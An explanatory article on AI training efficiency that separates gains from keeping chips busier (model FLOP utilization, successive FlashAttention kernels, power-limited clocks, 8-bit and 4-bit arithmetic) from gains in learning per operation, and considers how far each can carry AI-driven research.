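# Gains from using AI hardware better and gains from learning more per computation, and how far each can go

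## What is the difference between using chips better and learning more per operation?

Companies that train AI models can get more out of a fixed stock of chips in two ways. A systems gain, or hardware-utilization gain, lets the chips finish the same training computation in less time, because engineers keep them busier or switch to a faster form of arithmetic. A learning-efficiency gain is a change of method that lets the model reach the same performance with fewer arithmetic operations. The two look alike on a monthly computing bill, but most systems gains are capped by the chip's specified maximum speed, while the limit on learning efficiency is far off and disputed.

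### What training computes

A language model is a neural network, which turns an input into an output through multiplications and additions that use a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its input text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the stage that gives the model its general knowledge, the network predicts each next token in a huge body of text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

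Almost all the work in training is matrix multiplication, so the operations are easy to count. For each token, predicting (the forward pass) takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections (the backward pass) takes about four. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind, derives the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A network with 100 billion parameters that trains on 1.7 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^24 operations.

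The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. Many writers use "FLOPs" for both, but the distinction matters here because learning-efficiency gains reduce the number of FLOP, while systems gains raise the FLOP/s. For a sense of scale, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far fewer, according to a December 2026 disclosure by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

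### What a chip could do and what it does

Most developers train on GPUs, chips that began as graphics processors. A modern GPU is basically a set of cores that specialize in matrix multiplication, connected to a block of fast memory. Nvidia's H100 has 132 of these cores and the later B200 has 148, according to Google's *How to Think About GPUs*. The programs that run on a GPU are called kernels. Each kernel carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, or several combined, and a training run launches an enormous number of them.

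A chip's peak throughput is the highest FLOP/s it can reach in a given number format, according to its specification. The format matters because a chip multiplies short numbers faster than long ones. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). The newer B300 reaches 2,250 trillion.

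Real training falls well short of this. Cores wait for numbers to arrive from memory, and chips wait for one another. Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025), in *How to Scale Your Model*, warn that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations per second can easily deliver a tenth of that if it spends its time moving parameters around. The standard gauge of the shortfall is model FLOP utilization, or MFU, which Google introduced in its paper on PaLM, a 2022 language model:

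MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak throughput)

Suppose the 100-billion-parameter network trains on 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s, and processes 667,000 tokens a second. Each token takes 6 × 10^11 operations, so the chips do 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s of useful work out of a possible 10^18, and MFU is 40%.

MFU's numerator counts only the operations that the model itself requires, however it is implemented, according to MaxText's *Performance metrics*. Engineers short of memory often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. MFU excludes this recalculation because it keeps the chips busy without teaching the network anything. The "GPU utilization" percentage on a monitoring screen is a poor substitute for MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that utilization can stay high while MFU drops when data transfer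 is the bottleneck.

Published MFU figures also depend on which peak speed is the denominator. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* uses the peak for the run's number format. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) uses the 16-bit peak even for runs in 8-bit arithmetic, so that all its results share one scale. If a chip's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, an 8-bit run that reports 40% on that scale is using 20% of the chip's 8-bit peak.

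### How to tell what a model has learned

We need a measure of performance to say that a method reaches "the same performance" with fewer operations. The usual measure for pretraining is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A network that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this network's perplexity would be 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely options.

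Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor on a very large body of data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that pretraining loss helps forecast how strong a model will be but does not reflect the later reinforcement learning stage, which teaches models to solve problems and write code.

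Loss falls with training compute in a regular way. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall, and the basic form is

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the number of operations, E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes (text is partly unpredictable), and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from a series of smaller runs. Because α is small, progress by brute force is expensive. With α at 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, doubling the compute removes only about 3.4% of the reducible loss.

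The same curve can be used to convert an improvement in loss into an amount of compute. A new method's compute multiplier is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. If the new method cuts the reducible loss by 5% and α is again 0.05, the old method would need about 2.8 times as many operations. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the scaling curve for the company's 2025 methods, they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to do as well, so the year's multiplier is a little over three. Some multipliers change with the size of the run, which makes them harder to interpret.

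A falling loss does not by itself show that the training method has improved. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More chips, longer runs, busier chips and better learning would all lower log-perplexity. Separating these causes requires knowing how many operations were used to train each model.

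### The training-time identity

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the basic accounting relation: the compute a run needs equals the rate at which the hardware really works, multiplied by the time it takes. Writing the real rate as peak throughput times MFU and solving for time gives

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × peak throughput × MFU)

Systems gains enlarge the denominator. Learning-efficiency gains shrink the numerator.

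A training run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips of 10^15 FLOP/s each would take about 29 days at 40% MFU, because the cluster does 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second. Rewriting the kernels to raise MFU to 80% would cut the run to 14.5 days. A training method that reaches the same loss with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would also cut it to 14.5 days, with MFU still at 40%. Both improvements together would cut it to a little over seven days.

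The teams are level so far, but the kernel team has little room left to improve. MFU cannot exceed 100%, and even at 100% the run takes 11.6 days. The number of operations must also have a minimum, since a network cannot learn from data it never processes, but that minimum can't be looked up on a specification sheet.

A developer can also use either gain to train a stronger model. If the run still lasts 29 days, the kernel team's cluster performs 2 × 10^24 operations. The other team's cluster still performs 10^24, but these achieve as much as 2 × 10^24 would have under the old method. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls this old-method equivalent "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

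### Which techniques belong where

Fused attention is a clear example of using chips better. In a transformer, the standard network design for language, attention relates each token to the ones before it. FlashAttention, the best-known fused version, combines the steps of attention into a single kernel that reads and writes memory less often. The network still computes the same function, so it learns the same things in less time.

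FP8, arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, is also a systems gain, but it raises peak throughput, whereas fused attention raises MFU. FP8 can therefore lower the floor. On a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the 11.6 days in the example become 5.8. A developer can do the same with 4-bit numbers, but these reductions soon reach a limit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, points out that nobody can store a number in less than one bit.

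Improving the optimizer is one way to learn more per operation. The optimizer is the rule that turns the results of the backward pass into changes in the parameters, and a better rule reaches a given loss in fewer steps. Improving the data is another way. If developers filter out repetitive or worthless text, the network needs fewer tokens to reach a given ability. Loss is harder to compare when the training text changes, so Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared their models on a set of benchmark questions instead.

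Other techniques change both the number of operations per second and how much the network learns from each one. Low-precision arithmetic does this whenever its rounding errors hurt learning. If 8-bit arithmetic doubles the operations per second but the network needs 10% more tokens to reach the same loss, the net speedup is 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.8. Reporting only the operations per second would overstate it as 2.

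Sparse models (mixture-of-experts models) divide part of the network into many experts and send each token through only a few. Operations per token then depend on the active parameters, which can be a small fraction of the total, and the standard accounting excludes idle experts. Sparse models need fewer operations to reach a given performance, so this is a gain in learning efficiency. However, they use hardware less efficiently, because tokens must travel between chips to reach their experts and each expert receives a smaller batch of work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), counting only active parameters, gives an MFU of 21% for pretraining. Austin and colleagues state as a general rule that a 20% gain on benchmarks is irrelevant if it reduces hardware efficiency by 20%.

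Methods that make long inputs practical are the hardest to classify as either better chip use or more learning per operation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says that the memory demands of a long input would drive utilization almost to zero in the original transformer. Later forms of attention need much less memory, which counts as a systems gain if they are compared with the old design on the same long input. But no developer would have run the old design on that input. The newer methods made it possible to train on long documents, and a ratio of training times does not capture that. Patel and Han similarly think that model research in general has contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. They include sparse models, FlashAttention and the techniques that keep large training runs stable.

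Loose use of the term "compute multiplier" blurs the distinction further. In a 2025 passage quoted in the same February essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines a multiplier of two as getting a given score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He includes both changes to the model and better ways of running it on the hardware. The essay argues that this invites double-counting. Suppose a company trains at 60% utilization, buys more chips, sees utilization fall to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then raises it back to 60%. Restoring utilization is a real engineering gain, worth a factor of 1.5, but crediting the company with the full increase in chips and then multiplying by 1.5 for better algorithms counts that gain twice. The objection seems right, and counting operations rather than dollars avoids the problem because a change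 in utilization doesn't change the number of operations.

### Why the distinction matters when AI does the research

AI systems already do a good part of the work of improving AI. An independent analysis reported by AP (2026) found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Automated researchers are AI systems that propose, run and judge experiments with little human help. Developers can add them faster than they can add the chips those experiments need. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, ten times the labour on the same chips makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, because experiments become the bottleneck.

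Automated researchers can ease that bottleneck by using their existing chips better or by learning more from each operation. Raising utilization from 40% to 100%, the maximum, is equivalent to having 2.5 times as many chips, which in the same model speeds research up by about half, and that gain can't be repeated. If better learning methods let each experiment reach its result with a tenth of the operations, research would go about 2.8 times faster, and the chips' specifications don't rule out another tenfold reduction after that. Whether such methods exist, and whether AI systems can find them without ever larger test runs, is far less certain than the limit on utilization.

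Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the key question is whether the loop of AI improving AI can accelerate with compute held fixed. To answer it, forecasters commonly compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. If they measure the improvement in dollars or days, part of it came from keeping chips busier and using lower-precision numbers. Those gains have a limit, and a forecast that extends the trend will project them past it.

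## How do better kernels recover a chip's wasted time?

A better kernel recovers some of the time that a GPU's cores spend waiting for memory, either by moving less data or by computing while the data moves. FlashAttention is the best-documented example. Its developers have released four versions since 2022, each removing a different cause of waiting. A September 2026 refinement leaves so little idle time in one part of the computation that eliminating the rest would add less than 4% to that part's speed.

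### Memory and the roofline

A GPU has several levels of memory, and the larger ones are slower. On the H100, the main memory (HBM, for high-bandwidth memory) holds 80 GB and delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A 50 MB on-chip cache delivers about 12 trillion. Each core also has 228 KB of "shared memory" for the threads running on it, and together these memories deliver 31 trillion bytes a second, according to *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024). A kernel loads its inputs from HBM, computes on the chip and writes its results back to HBM.

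The roofline model gives an upper limit on how fast a kernel can run:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak throughput and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

A kernel's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte moved. The H100's main memory can keep up with the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s only if the kernel performs at least 295 operations per byte. A kernel with lower intensity is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not help it, while one with higher intensity is compute-bound.

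Doubling every entry in an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix of 16-bit numbers takes one operation per entry, plus two bytes of reading and two of writing, so the intensity is 0.25 operations per byte. At that intensity, the roofline limit is 0.84 trillion FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the peak. The job takes about 80 microseconds, though the arithmetic alone would take less than 0.1 microseconds at full speed.

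Multiplying two such matrices takes 2 × 8,192³ operations, or 1.1 trillion, and moves only three matrices, about 400 million bytes, which works out to 2,731 operations per byte. Moving the data takes 0.12 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.1 milliseconds, so the speed of the matrix units (Nvidia's "tensor cores") limits the multiplication. It does 16,000 times as many operations as the doubling in about 14 times the time. Well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80–90% of the H100's peak, according to Shah and colleagues.

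Operator fusion is the standard remedy for memory-bound work. If a network doubles every entry, adds a constant and then sets the negative entries to zero, three separate kernels make three round trips to HBM and take about 240 microseconds. A single kernel for all three steps makes one trip and takes 80. Compilers can fuse simple entry-by-entry steps automatically. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) point out in *FlashAttention* that fusion helps less during training, because the kernel must still write out many of the intermediate values for the backward pass. Attention was harder to fuse for a mathematical reason.

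### Computing attention in blocks

An attention layer computes three vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens measures how well one's query matches the other's key. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one by exponentiating every score and dividing by the sum of the results. The token's output is the weighted average of the values. Several "heads" do this in parallel with different vectors.

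The problem is the size of the score matrix, which has a row and a column for every token. Dao and colleagues tested GPT-2 medium, an older language model with 16 attention heads, on 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens. This produces 1.07 billion scores, which take up 2.1 GB as 16-bit numbers, compared with 0.13 GB for all the queries. A standard implementation writes the scores to HBM, reads them back to apply softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to multiply them by the values. These four transfers move 8.6 GB in the forward pass alone.

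For N tokens and vectors of length d, attention takes 4N²d operations and the four trips move 8N² bytes, so the intensity is about d/2 operations per byte, or 64 at the common length of d = 128. At that intensity, the roofline limits an H100 to about 22% of its peak, however long the input is.

FlashAttention keeps the score matrix out of HBM. The kernel cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for on-chip memory, a technique called tiling. It computes the scores for one block of queries and one block of keys, uses them immediately and discards them. But softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, and the kernel can't complete that sum until it has processed every block of keys. It also needs the row's largest score, which it subtracts before exponentiating to prevent overflow.

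The solution is to keep a running maximum m, a running sum ℓ and an unfinished output o for each query. When a new block arrives with scores s_j and values v_j, the kernel updates them:

m_new = max(m_old, largest s_j)

ℓ_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × ℓ_old + Σ e^(s_j − m_new)

o_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × o_old + Σ e^(s_j − m_new) × v_j

After the last block, o ÷ ℓ is the output. The factor e^(m_old − m_new) converts the old totals to the new maximum.

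Suppose a token's scores are 1 and 3 in the first block and 2 and 5 in the second, and the values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40. After the first block, m is 3, ℓ is e^(−2) + 1 = 1.135, and o is 10e^(−2) + 20 = 21.35. The second block raises the maximum to 5, so the kernel multiplies both totals by e^(−2), or 0.135, before adding the new terms. That gives ℓ = 1.203 and o = 44.38, and the output is o/ℓ = 36.88. Applying softmax to all four scores at once gives the same number, because the method is exact apart from rounding.

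The backward pass needs the weights again, but storing them would mean keeping the huge matrix in memory. FlashAttention saves only the final m and ℓ for each query (later versions combine them into one number, L = m + ln ℓ) and recalculates each weight as e^(s − L) from blocks of queries and keys. In the GPT-2 test on an A100, the H100's predecessor, this raised the operation count by 13%, but HBM traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB. The two passes together took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7, making attention almost six times as fast.

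Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact algorithm can need asymptotically fewer HBM accesses than their fused attention across the whole range of on-chip memory sizes. This limits how far memory traffic can be cut, but that traffic is already far from limiting the speed of fused attention. The formulas in *Sim-FA* (Zhou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) work out to N/2 operations per byte for an input of N tokens when the cache can hold one head's keys and values. For 8,192 tokens, that is 4,096 operations per byte, 14 times what the H100 needs to avoid waiting on memory.

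But each level of memory has its own roofline, and Zhou and colleagues think the on-chip cache is more likely to be the bottleneck than HBM. Different blocks of queries read the same keys and values, so the cache handles much more traffic than HBM does. With blocks of 128 queries, the same formulas give 126 operations per byte of cache traffic. At 12 trillion bytes a second, the cache could then support about 1,500 trillion FLOP/s, only one and a half times the chip's peak.

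### From FlashAttention-2 to FlashAttention-4

Even with less memory traffic, the first version of FlashAttention reached only 25–40% of the A100's peak. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, traced much of the loss to how the kernel divided its work. It gave each head of each sequence to a single core. Long inputs usually come in small batches, and a single sequence with 16 heads would occupy only 16 of the A100's 108 cores. The new version also splits each sequence along its length among cores.

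Within each core, groups of threads had been splitting the keys and combining their partial results through shared memory. Dao split the queries instead, so the groups no longer had to exchange anything in the forward pass. He also reduced the arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications, because the A100 performs 312 trillion matrix operations a second but only 19.5 trillion of other kinds, so each of the others takes as long as 16 matrix operations. For example, he postponed the division by ℓ to the end of the row, as in the recurrence above. Together these changes roughly doubled the speed, to 50–73% of peak.

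Attention is only part of a network, so the benefit to a whole training run depends on the length of the input. Dao trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Each A100 delivered 80 trillion FLOP/s without FlashAttention, 175 trillion with the first version and 225 trillion with the second. On inputs of about 2,000 tokens, the figures were 149, 189 and 205 trillion. The best result corresponds to an MFU of 72%, but the formula behind that percentage overstates the useful work. It counts all the attention scores, although a "causal mask" blanks out about half of them to stop the model from using later tokens to predict earlier ones.

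On the H100, FlashAttention-2 fell back to about 35% of peak. The newer chip had faster matrix units and could run them in the background while other units worked, but the old kernel didn't do this. Exponentials were now a large part of the problem, because the H100 computes them about 256 times more slowly than matrix operations. With d = 128, each score requires 512 matrix operations and one exponential, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix multiplications. If the two alternate, the matrix units are idle a third of the time.

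FlashAttention-3 overlaps softmax with matrix multiplication. Two groups of threads take turns, so one computes softmax while the other uses the matrix units. In one test this raised the speed from 570 to 620–640 trillion FLOP/s. Another change overlaps the two kinds of work within each group, and the finished kernel reached 740 trillion FLOP/s, 75% of peak. Shah and colleagues also built an 8-bit version, which reached almost 1,200 trillion. The matrix units run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the kernel sped up by a factor of only about 1.6, partly because the exponentials in softmax run no faster. In 4-bit attention, the exponentials would take an even larger share of the time.

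The next generation of chips worsened the imbalance even for 16-bit numbers. Each core of Nvidia's B200 performs 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle, twice as many as the H100's. It still computes only 16 exponentials per cycle and reads only 128 bytes from shared memory. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, worked out the cycles that each part of a core needs for a block of 256 queries and 128 keys:

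matrix multiplication: 4 × 256 × 128 × 128 ÷ 8,192 = 2,048 cycles

exponentials: 256 × 128 ÷ 16 = 2,048 cycles

shared memory: 1,536 cycles

The exponentials take as long as all the matrix multiplication, so any imperfection in the overlap adds time. Zadouri and colleagues moved 10–25% of the exponentials to the units that do ordinary multiplication and addition. They split 2^x into a whole-number power, which the kernel can write directly into the exponent bits of the result, and a fractional power, which it approximates with a cubic polynomial. The polynomial's relative error is at most about 0.009%. Rounding the result to 16 bits introduces an error of up to 0.39% anyway, so the approximation has little effect on the result.

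The kernel also now rescales less often in the recurrence. It keeps the old maximum until switching to the new one would require a correction by a factor of more than 256. The final division still gives the right answer because ℓ and o always use the same reference point. A third improvement is to start the longest pieces of work first. With a causal mask, later tokens attend to more keys and take longer, so leaving them until last would leave some cores idle. On an H200, which is an H100 with faster memory, this reordering alone improved performance by 4–8% in standard multi-head attention.

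The backward pass has a different bottleneck, shared-memory traffic. Its five matrix multiplications per block take 2,560 cycles, but the traffic took 3,328 cycles in the first design. Zadouri and colleagues cut this to 2,688 cycles by pairing thread blocks so that each loads only half of a common input. That is still 5% more than the matrix multiplications take.

FlashAttention-4 reached 1,613 trillion FLOP/s on the B200, 71% of peak, and its forward pass was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as that of cuDNN 9.13, Nvidia's library. Newer versions of cuDNN use many of the same techniques and perform about as well. The B300 computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, so approximating them with polynomials matters less on the newer chip.

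| Version | Chip | Main cause of waiting it removed | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | Moving the score matrix to and from HBM | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | Idle cores and exchanges between threads | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | Matrix units waiting for exponentials | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | Scarce exponential units and shared-memory bandwidth | up to 71% |

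The last column has barely risen since 2023. Each new chip widened the gap again, and the next kernel version narrowed it to about where it had been. Much of the kernel engineering has gone into keeping up with faster matrix units, so multiplying the versions' speedups together would wrongly suggest that its gains compound steadily.

### How little idle time is left

On the B200, the forward pass now wastes very little time, at least for unmasked attention. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026), a draft from September, starts from FlashAttention-4's design and replaces the running maximum with a constant fixed in advance. Subtracting any constant from a whole row of scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged, provided the exponentials stay within the number format's range. With no maximum to update, the kernel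 no longer needs the rescaling step. It also replaces all the hardware exponentials in this pass with a faster approximation.

Profiling the kernel on sequences of 8,192 tokens showed that the matrix units were busy for about 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles. Those 2,048 cycles match the minimum from the FlashAttention-4 analysis. Removing every idle cycle would raise throughput by only about 3.7%. At a given clock speed, rearranging the work cannot gain more than that. Further gains require fewer matrix operations or a number format that the chip processes faster.

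Part of this speed comes from coarser arithmetic. The approximate exponentials are 4–7% too large, though dividing by their sum cancels most of that error. In unmasked attention, the largest relative error in the query gradients (the corrections that the backward pass computes) was 1.5%, compared with 0.24% for FlashAttention-4. Stashuk and colleagues checked accuracy on random inputs and did not train a model. Any slowdown in learning from the extra error would offset some of the 13% speedup they measured over FlashAttention-4 in the unmasked forward pass.

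The kernel has more room to improve when it uses a causal mask, as language models do in training. On inputs of 1,024 tokens, the forward pass ran at 692 trillion FLOP/s with the mask and 1,558 trillion without it. The gap narrowed on longer inputs. At 32,768 tokens, the speeds were 1,489 trillion with the mask and 1,787 trillion without it. Masked work comes in shorter stretches, which leave less matrix multiplication to run while the exponentials finish. In the masked forward pass, the new design was 1.5% slower than FlashAttention-4.

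The backward pass has more idle time to recover, even without a mask. An earlier version of the same group's kernel kept the matrix units busy for only 75.3% of cycles. Some of the five multiplications must wait for results from others. The intermediate results also share a small on-chip store, so a new result cannot overwrite an old one until every step that needs the old one has finished. Eliminating all this idle time would make the backward pass about a third faster. Because the backward pass does two and a half times as much matrix arithmetic as the forward pass, perfect scheduling in both would speed up unmasked attention by about a quarter.

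### Why busy matrix units still miss the rated speed

A kernel that keeps the matrix units busy for 96% of cycles does not reach 96% of the chip's specified peak. The peak assumes a particular clock speed. The B200's peak is 8,192 operations per core per cycle × 148 cores × 1.85 billion cycles per second, or about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. If the clock slows down, the matrix units do less work per second even when they are just as busy.

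Stashuk and colleagues profiled the kernel on a B200 limited to 750 watts. They estimate that it averaged 1,128 trillion FLOP/s at that limit across a range of input lengths, or half the chip's specified peak. If the matrix units were about equally busy at every length, the clock must have averaged about 1 billion cycles a second. In a separate benchmark with a 1,000-watt limit, the kernel ran at 1,748 trillion FLOP/s on inputs of 8,192 tokens, or 78% of peak.

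Direct measurements on the B300 support this explanation. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* describes a stress test with very large matrix multiplications, in which the chip's power limiter was active in 99.3% of readings. The median clock speed fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz and throughput from 1,366 to 1,163 trillion FLOP/s, while the work per clock cycle hardly changed.

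Memory and cores share the same power limit. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) compared the H100 with the H200 on matrix multiplication with 64-bit numbers. At the same power limit, the H200 was slightly slower because its faster memory drew more power and left less for the cores.

Memory-bound kernels are much less sensitive to these power limits. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured a language model generating text for a single user, a task that consists mostly of reading parameters from memory. The model produced about 48 tokens a second at limits of 400, 500 and 600 watts per GPU. At 300 watts, the clock dropped far enough that the speed fell by a factor of 3.1.

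GPUs can run some workloads above their specified clock speed. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) found that most GPUs exceeded it by 5–16% on a particle-physics task, because Nvidia's chips speed up automatically when power and temperature allow. A chip that held such a clock speed through heavy matrix multiplication would exceed its specified peak performance, but keeping all the matrix units busy uses up the power needed for the higher speed.

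How much a better kernel can help a chip running at 50% MFU therefore depends on why its utilization is low. If the matrix units are idle half the time, a better kernel might nearly double the speed. If they are busy 96% of the time at a reduced clock, it can add only a few percent, and closing the rest of the gap depends on electricity and cooling. On power-limited chips, software alone cannot raise utilization from 40% to 100%, so kernel engineers, human or automated, have less than that 2.5-fold gain left to find.

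## How much faster can the same chips go?

The 2.5-fold limit on speeding up a training run at 40% MFU holds only if the number format stays the same. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic raises the limit to tenfold on chips whose 4-bit peak is four times their 16-bit peak. Measured gains are much smaller. In one detailed test from September 2026, 4-bit training ran about twice as fast as an ordinary 16-bit run, and its training loss ended 2% higher.

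### Utilization since 2019

Utilization in large runs did not trend upward over seven years. In the table, Megatron-LM is an early Nvidia system for training language models on many GPUs, MegaScale is a later one from ByteDance, and Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 are models from Meta.

| Run | Year | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | one V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
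| MegaScale | 2024 | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | about 32,000 H100 | 39% of the 16-bit peak |
| Beam | 2026 | B300 | 21% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The Megatron-LM figure comes from a single chip, so it includes no delays from waiting for other chips. Llama 4 trained in 8-bit arithmetic, and its 39% of the 16-bit peak is only about 20% of the 8-bit peak. Beam is a sparse model, which lowers its MFU. Smaller projects also often have lower MFU. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports medians of 19–21% for two small Turkish models trained on a supercomputer's H100s. For a large, well-run dense model in 16-bit arithmetic, 40% is a reasonable starting estimate.

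### What idle chips wait for

Even perfect kernels would leave a large cluster idle part of the time, because its chips have to exchange data. The biggest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 GB at 16 bits each, ten times the memory of an H100. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta spread each copy of the network over 128 GPUs and ran 64 or 128 copies side by side on different text. Within a copy, the eight GPUs of each server shared every matrix multiplication, and each of the 16 servers held different layers.

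All the copies must combine their corrections at every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates this kind of overhead at roughly 10–15% on 64 GPUs. Chips can send data while they compute, so the exchange adds time only when there is too little computation to cover it. When Meta went from 8,192 GPUs to 16,384, it kept the batch (the text that the whole cluster processes in one step) at 16 million tokens. This halved the text each copy processed per step, which Meta says is why MFU fell from 43% to 41%. A larger batch would have given each chip more computation per step, but beyond a certain batch size the network learns less per token.

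The groups of layers work like stations on an assembly line. The last station has nothing to do until the first piece of text arrives, and others run out of work at the end of the step. The lost time follows a simple formula:

idle time ÷ working time = (stages − 1) ÷ (V × M)

M is the number of pieces the batch is cut into, and V is the number of separate sets of layers on each GPU. With four stages, 16 pieces and one set of layers per GPU, the ratio is 3/16, or 19%. Giving each GPU two smaller sets halves the ratio but requires more messages. With 16 stages, 16 pieces and one set per GPU, the ratio would be 94%, so long pipelines depend on giving each GPU more than one set.

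All the GPUs work in step, so one broken part can stop the whole job. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributed 78% to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A slow GPU is harder to find than a broken one and can delay thousands of others. Throughput also varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because midday heat affected the chips' clock speeds.

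Automated recovery kept more than 90% of the elapsed time productive, but MFU figures usually leave out the lost time. A cluster that runs at 41% MFU and is productive 90% of the time does 37% of the computation its specification allows. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, MFU falls from 21% to 18% once the average includes the slow steps after each restart.

### Numbers with fewer bits

Shorter number formats raise a chip's peak speed. On Nvidia's GB200, matrix multiplication is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit and four times as fast in 4-bit, according to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). On the newer GB300, 4-bit is six times as fast as 16-bit.

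A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size and a fraction that supplies the detail. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. FP4, the 4-bit format, has two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign.

Training with so few values requires each small block of numbers to share a scale. If the largest number in a block is 12, dividing the block by 2 brings that number down to 6, the top of the range. The block can then represent 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, so a value of 4.3 becomes 4. But a single outlier can round most of the other numbers in its block to zero. If the largest number is 120, the scale has to be 20, the smallest nonzero value is 10, and 4.3 becomes 0.

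Nvidia's chips support two versions of this scheme. In MXFP4, each block has 32 numbers, and its scale must be a power of two. In NVFP4, each block has 16 numbers and a more precise 8-bit scale, and the whole matrix also has its own scale. Smaller blocks limit the damage from outliers but take up more memory. Including the block scales, NVFP4 needs 4.5 bits per number and MXFP4 needs 4.25.

### What 4-bit training has achieved

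Nvidia tested NVFP4 by training a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and trained the same model in 8-bit arithmetic for comparison. The 4-bit run needed several precautions. Rounding errors in the same direction add up over a long run, so Nvidia rounded the gradients up or down at random. A value of 2.4, for example, has a 40% chance of becoming 3 and a 60% chance of becoming 2, which makes the average correct. To shrink outliers, Nvidia multiplied both inputs of some matrix multiplications by a matrix that mixes neighbouring values, turning the pair (8, 0) into (5.7, 5.7), for example. Applying the same matrix to both inputs leaves their product unchanged, apart from rounding.

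Even so, training diverged when every linear layer (a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters) ran in 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia kept 16% of these layers in BF16 and also left attention in higher precision. The loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit run's for most of training, but the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% by the end. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the 8-bit model. It scored about three points lower on coding.

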